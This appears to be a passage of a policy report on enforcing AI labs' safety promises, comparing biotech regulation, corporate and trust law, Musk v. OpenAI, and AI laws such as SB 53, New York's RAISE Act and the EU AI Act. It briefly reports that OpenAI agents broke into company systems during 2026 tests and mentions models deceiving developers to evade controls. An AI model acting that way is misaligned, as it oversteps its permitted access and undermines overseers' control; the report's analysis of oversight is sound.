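In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University described a way to edit embryos without the large deletions that earlier methods caused (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). Safety is still hard to check, because an edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells and a clinic can safely remove only a few for testing. If a fifth of the cells carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five at random, there is a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that all five look healthy.

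A company could also work abroad. Preventive reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin says it will operate only in the United States. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has instead pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. Those laws seem unlikely to allow the work, because a state cannot lift a federal restriction, and the federal Right to Try law covers only drugs that have completed a phase 1 trial.

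Outside patent holders can also restrict what these companies do. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newest gene-editing methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to make heritable changes in people. A rich backer cannot buy permission that the institute refuses to sell, but the institute's patents apply only in countries where it obtained them.

### What carries over to AI

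The rule that a sponsor must supply enough evidence would transfer well to AI. If a lab's testers disagreed about how dangerous a new model was, an agency with the FDA's powers could treat the disagreement as a reason to wait, and the founder could not replace the agency's staff.

AI employees would also benefit from having an agency they could warn. Cheung could write to one that had the right to enter Theranos's laboratory. The X employees who warned managers about Grok's image tools in 2025 had no American agency with the right to inspect the model and switch it off. Inspectors of an AI lab would need access to its test results and internal records, and enough expertise to understand them.

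The largest difference is that a drug trial needs permission before it starts, while a training run generally does not. A drug company also has a strong reason to cooperate, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. An AI lab can usually release a model without anyone's approval.

Choosing when to run a check is also harder in AI than in biotech. Drug companies test on animals before people, but a lab cannot fully know what a model can do until after training it. A check just before release would miss dangers inside the lab, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into company systems during internal tests in 2026. A check before training would come early enough, but regulators would have to rely on forecasts and results from smaller models.

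Halting work may also achieve less in AI than in biotech. Doctors can take patients off an experimental drug, and a lab can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But a lab that has published a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, cannot recall the copies. Publishing a model this way is similar to making a heritable gene edit, which can pass to later generations even after the work stops.

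Ethics boards fit AI less well than clinical holds do. The boards exist mainly to protect volunteers, who can read about the risks and refuse to take part, but people harmed by an AI system may never have used it. A board that the lab chose and paid would also have the same weakness as Coast IRB.

Large AI projects are harder to hide than He Jiankui's experiment, which needed a few couples, a clinic and a small team. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so suppliers and power companies know that something is being built. But they may not know what the lab is training, and a regulator would need the right to ask.

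## When a safety promise can be enforced in court

AI labs have no equivalent of the FDA, so most of what they owe the public rests on their own promises. Suppose a lab says, "We will not release a model that fails our safety tests", and then releases one that failed. Whether anyone can sue the lab depends on the legal form of the promise and on who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

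The table shows the same promise in six legal forms. It follows American law, mainly that of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, and California, where they are based. It leaves out newer AI safety statutes, which can change some of the answers.

| Form of the promise | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order | Can the lab change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
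| Public statement | Consumer protection agencies; investors who traded on it | The lab misled people about something important; investors must also prove intent or recklessness, and a loss | An end to the deception; compensation for investors | Yes |
| Published safety framework | The same | The same, though exact wording makes a breach easier to show | The same | Yes, usually by publishing a new version |
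| Contract | The other party | A binding promise, a breach and usually a loss | Compensation; sometimes an order to keep the promise | No, unless the contract allows it |
| Public benefit charter | Shareholders above a minimum size | The directors failed to weigh the public purpose properly | An order to the directors; rarely money | No, but the board and a majority of shareholder votes normally can |
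| Gift with conditions | The donor, or whoever the gift names as the next recipient | The condition was binding and the lab broke it | Return or transfer of the money | No, it needs the donor or a court |
| Charitable trust | The state attorney general, the trustees and sometimes the donor | The donor meant to bind the property to a purpose, and its holder broke that duty | Repayment, removal of trustees or an end to the misuse | No, it needs a court |

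Because the lab writes the tests, every form of the promise has the same weakness. The lab could lower the pass mark, or replace a test that the model failed with an easier one, and still claim to have kept its word. A lawyer who wanted to make the promise enforceable would specify the test, its version, the pass mark and who runs the test.

### Statements and safety frameworks

Members of the public usually cannot enforce a safety promise that a lab makes to everyone, because contract law generally requires an exchange, and people who read a lab's blog post have given the lab nothing in return. However, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers, and investors can sue if they bought shares because of a false statement.

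It is hard to prove that a statement about the future was deceptive, because the lab may have meant it and later changed its mind. A false claim that a released model had passed its tests would be much easier to challenge. If one founder owns the whole lab, it has no outside investors who could sue. The commission could still act, but it has little authority over genuine nonprofits.

Safety frameworks are more precise than slogans, but labs can rewrite them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI against six standards from political theory. The voluntary commitments of leading labs did worst, failing four of the six standards, including accountability, which Rost defines as Bovens does. Labs decide which risks their commitments cover, judge for themselves whether they have met them, and revise them without anyone else's permission. The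 FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI got the highest possible rating for accountability.

Rost's main example is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside observers thought the new version weakened several commitments. One change meant that Anthropic had to guard against model theft by a narrower range of insiders. Anthropic made this change days before releasing the first model it placed under those security rules. According to Rost, nobody outside the company could penalise it for the revision or make it justify the decision.

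Rost was the only rater and accepts that another analyst might score borderline cases differently. The finding about Anthropic also concerns only outsiders. Anthropic's policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so people without a financial stake could at least object. A founder-controlled lab has no such body unless the founder creates one. xAI put three versions of its framework into effect between August 2025 and June 2026 and didn't need any outsider's consent.

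An unenforceable promise can still affect what a lab does. Rost notes that several labs have delayed or restricted releases because of their own test results. Staff can quote a written commitment in an internal argument, and journalists can compare it with what the lab did. But a lab under commercial pressure can weaken its commitment, which gives its rivals a reason to weaken theirs.

### Contracts

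A lab could instead make the promise in a contract with a customer, an investor or a supplier of computing power. The other party could then sue without showing that the lab had lied, but would normally need to show a loss to collect much money.

A hospital might pay for access to a lab's models and, in return, get the lab's promise not to release any model that fails a test for helping people make biological weapons. If the lab broke the promise but nobody misused the model, the hospital would have lost nothing, so a court would award it little or no compensation. The hospital could ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids the release, but it would have to learn about the failed test in time and convince a judge that money could not compensate for the harm.

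If someone misused the model, the victims usually could not enforce the hospital's contract, because they were not parties to it. They might sue the lab for negligence over their injuries, but only after the harm had happened.

Founder-financed labs are likely to sign fewer contracts with safety clauses, because they may have no outside investors or paying customers to ask for them. People who use a free model generally accept the lab's standard terms, which often let the lab change them later.

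### Benefit corporations and xAI

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty to weigh its stated purpose, but that purpose is usually broad. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Anthropic's charter, which commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who released a model after it failed a safety test could argue that its medical uses outweighed the danger. Delaware law protects such a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could have made.

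Delaware also limits who can bring the case. In a private company, a shareholder or group of shareholders must own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made many more people able to sue over its purpose. SpaceX's 3 per cent threshold for derivative suits is far harder to meet.

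If a benefit corporation has one shareholder, only that person can sue to enforce its purpose, however badly a decision affects employees, customers or neighbours. The owner would be suing directors they chose, over a decision they could have told those directors to reverse. The owner can also remove the purpose, since the company needs only board approval and a majority of shareholder votes to become an ordinary corporation, unless its charter requires more.

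xAI gave up its benefit status without any public announcement. Musk had set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the form. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its effect on society and a public report. In May 2024, xAI ended this status, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC. It had not delivered the annual reports.

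The change went unnoticed for about a year. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer and Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a public benefit corporation. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public mission.

MediaPost reports that xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre a month after dropping its benefit corporation status. Keeping the status might have made little difference, because residents could not have sued under the benefit corporation law. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, instead relied on the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets members of the public sue polluters.

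Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different legal structures, all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. She attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI, which forces labs to keep raising funds. If she is right, a founder's fortune could remove much of that pressure, but it could also leave the lab without outside shareholders who could sue.

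### Gifts with conditions

A donor to a nonprofit lab can make a gift conditional on the safety promise. To enforce the promise in court, the donor must show that it was a condition of the gift, because courts often treat looser wording as a nonbinding wish.

In 2005, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over $1 million it had given to the University of California, Los Angeles, for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. Few donors write agreements as careful as this one, which set out what the professor had to do and required the money to go to another medical school if the university did not follow the terms.

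A lab that breaks even a well-drafted condition on a gift risks losing only the gift. If it expected to earn billions from a model, it could return a $10 million gift and release the model anyway. If the founder is the only donor, the only person entitled to complain about a breach also runs the lab, and can waive the condition whenever it becomes inconvenient.

A charitable trust is stronger because the donor permanently gives up control of the property. The trustee must use it for the stated purpose, and a court can remove the trustee or make them repay what they misused. A donor can create a trust without using the word "trust", so informal promises from a lab's early days can end up in court.

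### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) puts his gifts to it at $38 million, while Fortune (2025) puts them at around $45 million. He first sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August.

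Two claims reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given the money to a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone, and that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had used it to build a business. The second was unjust enrichment, meaning they had gained something they could not fairly keep. Musk accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments.

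Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. He also asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). His expert witness attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts.

#### The dispute over the gifts

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. But according to Fortune, she indicated that the whole case depended on whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and that she would be inclined to stop the restructuring if they had.

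OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers said Musk had known this and sued because he could not have sole control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders had agreed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the lawyers also argued Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust. The lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion.

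Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that a large stake did not make up for losing the mission. He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about an old journal entry, which said it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

#### The verdict of 18 May 2026

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so it was on time only if it arose on or after 5 August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove the limits on investors' profits.

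Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to dismiss the case on timing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The jury was advisory, so she could have rejected its finding. She adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman quotes her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

The verdict form, described by The Decoder (2026), shows that jurors answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, or whether one had ever existed. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, still called the decision "substantive" and said that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The jury's answer is consistent with that explanation, but also with a donor honestly misunderstanding when the time limit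 for suing began.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his complaint that the court had ruled on a "calendar technicality". Reports of the verdict mention his plan to appeal but no filing.

An appeals court would review Gonzalez Rogers's ruling more than the jury's answer. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Appeals judges seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, so Musk's chances look poor. If he won the appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings on the claims the jury never reached.

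#### Lessons for safety promises

Legal observers quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) said the case still raised major questions about founders' promises. Courts have not yet decided whether emails and conversations from an AI lab's founding can bind it years later. Donors who want certainty should put the purpose in a signed document and sue soon after they see a breach.

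That second piece of advice is harder to follow when the promise is about safety. OpenAI's for-profit arm was public knowledge from 2019, but a lab can keep a failed safety test secret. The time limit might then start only when the donor discovered the failure or reasonably should have discovered it. The two sides could spend years arguing over that date, as Musk and OpenAI did.

The case also shows how slowly courts work. Nearly 21 months passed between the federal complaint and the start of the trial. A judge can grant an injunction much sooner, but Musk asked for one and did not get it. Even a quick injunction would come too late for a model people had already downloaded.

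### State attorneys general

Few disputes about a charity's purpose involve a donor like Musk. A charity exists to benefit the public, so usually no single person can show that they own what it misused. If anyone could sue, charities would have to spend much of their money on lawyers. American states therefore give the main responsibility for enforcing a charity's purpose to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who acts for the public.

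Attorneys general have many other duties and can decline to act. In April 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to join Musk's lawsuit. But he and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees and charities were among those who had petitioned them to act.

Lawfare describes a letter warning the two officials that OpenAI's decision-makers would lose their "primary fiduciary duty" to the charitable mission, because directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the mission against profit.

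The terms of October 2025 partly met this objection. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' returns out of the decision. They can still weigh profit in other decisions. OpenAI also agreed to:

- keep a safety committee in the nonprofit with the power to halt a release;
- have at least two nonprofit directors, including that committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board, within a year;
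- give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance;
- remain in California.

These terms are stronger than a published framework because OpenAI cannot rewrite them alone, and a state official can go to court if the company breaks them. They are still weaker than the promise that no model will be released after failing a test, because the committee may halt a release but can also decide that a failed test does not justify halting it. An attorney general would have a much clearer case if OpenAI ignored the committee's order to halt a release than if the committee never gave that order.

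Bonta and Jennings had this influence because OpenAI held charitable property and wanted to reorganise it. They could not have demanded the same terms from xAI or Prometheus, which started as companies and hold no such property. A state attorney general can act against a nonprofit even if its founder finances it, as Washington State's could have done with Ai2 while Paul Allen was paying its bills. But the attorney general would have had to show that Ai2's directors had misused its property or neglected their duties, and a risky release made in sincere pursuit of open research might not amount to either.

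### How a sole founder could make a promise binding

A founder who owns the whole lab can make its safety promise enforceable only by giving someone else the right to enforce it. The simplest way would be a contract with an outside testing organisation, under which the lab pays an agreed sum if it releases a model that fails the organisation's tests. But American courts refuse to enforce such a payment if it is far above a reasonable estimate of the organisation's loss, which would be very small.

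The founder could instead put money into a charitable trust run by independent trustees. If an outside tester certified a breach, the trustees would have to spend the money on a cause that the founder had not chosen and could not change. This would make breaking the promise expensive, though perhaps not expensive enough, since a deposit of $1 billion is half a per cent of a $200 billion fortune.

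A special share, held by an outside body, would come closer to preventing the release. The lab's charter could require that body's consent before the lab released a model that had failed a named test, or before it changed this rule. The founder could keep every other share and all the profits. But the outside body would need a right to see the test results, or it might not learn of a failure until the model was public.

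## Which AI safety laws reach a lab with no investors or revenue

A founder who refuses to give anyone else a legal right over the lab may still have duties under AI safety laws. Most of these laws apply only to organisations with a particular feature, such as large revenue, users in a certain country or publicly traded shares. A lab funded by its founder may lack that feature.

A hypothetical lab in California is wholly owned by its founder and sells nothing. It has just trained a general-purpose model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. On H100s, the training would have taken about 139 million chip-hours and cost almost $280 million at $2 an hour.

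### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which defines two groups of developers:

- A "frontier developer" is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
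- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The computing test counts later modifications as well as the original training run. A lab that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in further training would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and exceed the threshold. The example lab is well above the threshold, so it is a frontier developer whatever its income.

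Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, listing the model's intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the lab. This applies even if the lab gives the model away, but not if it keeps the model to itself. The lab must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger.

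However, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large frontier developers, so the example lab could skip its release report or hide an incident without risking a fine under the act. The attorney general might try to use California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties against businesses that break other statutes. The lab would argue that the legislature chose to spare developers like it from penalties.

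The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

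Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

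SB 53 makes a safety framework more binding than an ordinary public promise, because the state can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework even if the developer misled nobody. But the developer still writes the framework, and a vague one is hard to break. A $1 million fine is also small for a founder who spends $1 billion a year on a lab, which is about $1 million every nine hours.

### When a founder's other companies count

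SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, which includes the founder and every other company the founder controls. If the example lab's founder also owns a chain of shops with $600 million in yearly sales, the lab is a large frontier developer even though it earns nothing.

However, a founder who has sold their businesses and now holds only cash and small stakes in other people's companies could spend billions on the lab and leave it in SB 53's lighter category. The law does not specify whether money from selling shares counts as "gross revenues", but accountants would not normally include it.

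SB 53 also leaves "control" undefined, which would matter for Jeff Bezos and Prometheus. He probably controls both Prometheus and Blue Origin, in which case Blue Origin's revenue would count. He chairs Amazon's board but owns less than a tenth of its shares, so lawyers could argue either way about whether Amazon's revenue counts. Revenue would matter only if Prometheus trained a general-purpose model above the computing threshold, and its tools for designing physical objects might be too specialised to qualify.

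A lab funded by a hedge fund, as DeepSeek was, could move between the two categories from year to year. For example, a founder's fund that manages $8 billion, charges a 1 per cent annual fee and keeps 20 per cent of its gains would earn $560 million in a year when it gained 30 per cent ($80 million in fees and $480 million from the gains). If it gained only 10 per cent the next year, it would earn $240 million, so the lab would no longer have to publish a safety framework, even if its models had become more dangerous.

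Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that companies will organise themselves to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. The law makes this harder by counting affiliates' revenue, so moving a lab's sales to a sister company doesn't lower the total. This rule doesn't help when a founder can fund a lab without sales.

The stated reason for SB 53's lighter requirements on some developers is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable sign of size for an ordinary business, but not for a lab that can spend $280 million on one training run while earning nothing. The legislature seems to have expected its definitions to need revision. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them so that "large" describes "well-resourced frontier developers".

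A spending test would fit that aim better than a revenue test. But the department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and a private lab's spending is hard to see. Any change would need a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risk.

Ziosi describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. Those checks depend on what companies submit, and the example lab would not have to give the state a framework or summaries of internal risk.

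### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that the law firm Davis Polk says brought it closer to SB 53. The act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same computing threshold, revenue test and affiliates rule as SB 53.

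The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The example lab could avoid it by keeping its model and the people who work on it in California. If the lab released the model to New Yorkers, it would have to publish a short report like the one California requires and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But as in California, only large developers face fines for breaking these duties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

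New York requires more of large developers than California does. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how they approach it. They must also file a statement of ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. A developer that fails to file must pay $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

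A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, so regulators would learn who owns a founder-financed lab. A publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50 per cent. Elon Musk owns slightly less than half of SpaceX's equity, so he might not appear on xAI's statement, although he controls SpaceX, its parent company. Regulators could prevent this omission by deciding that an ownership "interest" includes voting power.

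Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the lab, and must assess whether the lab has given senior staff the power to carry out their safety duties. At a founder-controlled lab, the auditor might have to report that the founder can overrule those staff. The audit requirement has the same $500 million revenue threshold, so the example lab would not need an auditor.

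AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' approach, arguing that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for light rules on large developers, who must at least disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. It is a weaker argument for the lower tier, where a lab can train an equally powerful model and disclose little more than the model's purpose.

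These laws mainly require a lab to make disclosures, file reports and follow its own framework. None gives regulators an equivalent of the clinical hold, which can delay or suspend a drug trial.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test for developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The example lab trained its model with 20 times that amount. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

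These duties begin only when the developer places the model on the EU market. The act excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to an explanatory passage, the rules also don't cover purely internal use, provided that it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. If the example lab used its model only for its own research in California, the act would probably not apply, however dangerous the model was.

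Publishing the model for Europeans to download would probably bring the lab under the EU AI Act. The act covers models released for free, but only if they are supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A lab that sells nothing might argue that it has no commercial activity. Regulators could reply that a planned release by a company with hundreds of paid staff is close enough to count. The act's lighter rules for open-source models would not help, because they do not apply to models with systemic risk.

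The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to fix problems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the example lab, which has no turnover, could be fined up to €15 million. The lab faces no comparable penalty in California for a late incident report, though €15 million is far less than the training run cost.

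The commission can also take a model off the market. A spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This would worry a company with many European customers more than a lab with none.

Enforcement has only just begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in by OpenAI's agents from a company blog post.

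Developers can show that they comply with the act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those that do not sign must still comply and show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI and Meta each have a single controlling founder, but Google signed in full even though two founders together control its parent, so these cases do not establish that founder control makes a lab less cooperative.

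An amendment to the act also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, as Grok did. The ban is due to take effect on 2 December 2026 and applies regardless of how much computing power a developer used.

### China's rules and DeepSeek

China's main rules for generative AI have no computing or revenue threshold. Since August 2023, they have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether or not users pay. They explicitly exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. DeepSeek could therefore train and study models internally without being subject to these rules, but they do cover its free chatbot.

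A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. It must use lawfully obtained training data and explain its data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. It must also keep out prohibited content, including material that threatens the state. If it refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content.

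Liang Wenfeng's voting control gives him no defence against such an order. Chinese officials therefore have more direct power over DeepSeek's chatbot than California officials have over the example lab. But the Chinese rules deal mostly with content and data, so a lab could comply with them and still release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

American state laws might also apply to DeepSeek. JD Supra notes that California's SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in the state. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, was too small to qualify. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six operations by the number of parameters in use (37 billion) and the number of text fragments in the training data (14.8 trillion). The result for V3 is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's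 threshold. DeepSeek's later models may have used much more computation.

### Consumer protection and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a lab without an AI statute. In 2026, it opened inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have many paying customers. The example lab has no paying customers, but if it gave its model away and lied about the model's safety, the commission might still have a case on behalf of the people who used it. If the lab kept the model private, there would be no consumers to mislead or injure.

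Since SpaceX listed in June 2026, securities law has required it to publish regular reports on its finances and main risks. The company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about xAI, but it generally has to disclose a problem only if the problem is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Importance to investors is a poor measure of public danger at a company as large as SpaceX, which was worth almost $1.8 trillion at the offering price. An accident that did $1 billion of damage would reach the level that California counts as catastrophic, but paying for all of it would cost SpaceX only about 0.06 per cent of its value. Lawsuits or the loss of a national market could make the accident more important to investors. The example lab has no outside investors, so it would owe nobody this kind of disclosure.

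### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower law reaches more labs than most of the other laws do, because every lab has employees. SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies to all frontier developers, including the example lab. It protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate.

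If the founder fires the employee for this, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy before the trial, and the lab cannot suspend that order by appealing. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. These employee protections are the only part of SB 53 that carries a penalty for the example lab.

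Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. The law's whistleblower chapter also does not protect covered employees who go to the press.

California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap, because it protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. This gives some force to duties that carry no fine. If the example lab concealed an incident, the attorney general could not seek a penalty under SB 53, but the general law would protect an ordinary engineer who reported the breach.

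Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. At a founder-controlled lab, a report about the founder would go to directors the founder can replace.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois has adopted some, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. Since SpaceX went public, federal law has also protected its employees who report fraud against shareholders.

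### Federal pre-emption and new bills

Congress could pre-empt many of the state duties, meaning override them with federal law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

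In June 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

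Trump also signed an order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models. The review is voluntary, so a founder with no need for official approval can decline it.

California may go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development through "speed limits". Those limits could apply to the example lab if they depended only on computing power, but a $500 million revenue test would probably exempt it again.

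### What each law depends on

The table is based on the law as of early December 2026, plus the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027. Its entries are for a lab whose founder controls no other company with significant revenue.

| Law | What it depends on | If the example lab keeps its model private | If it publishes the model free of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | Computing power | Applies, but with no fines | Applies, but with no fines |
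| SB 53, large-developer duties | Computing power and revenue | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law, basic duties | Computing power and activity in the state | Apply only if the lab develops or runs the model there | Probably apply, but with no fines under the RAISE Act |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law, large-developer duties | Computing power, revenue and activity in the state | Do not apply | Do not apply |
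| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Computing power and release on the EU market | Probably do not apply | Probably apply, with fines of up to €15 million |
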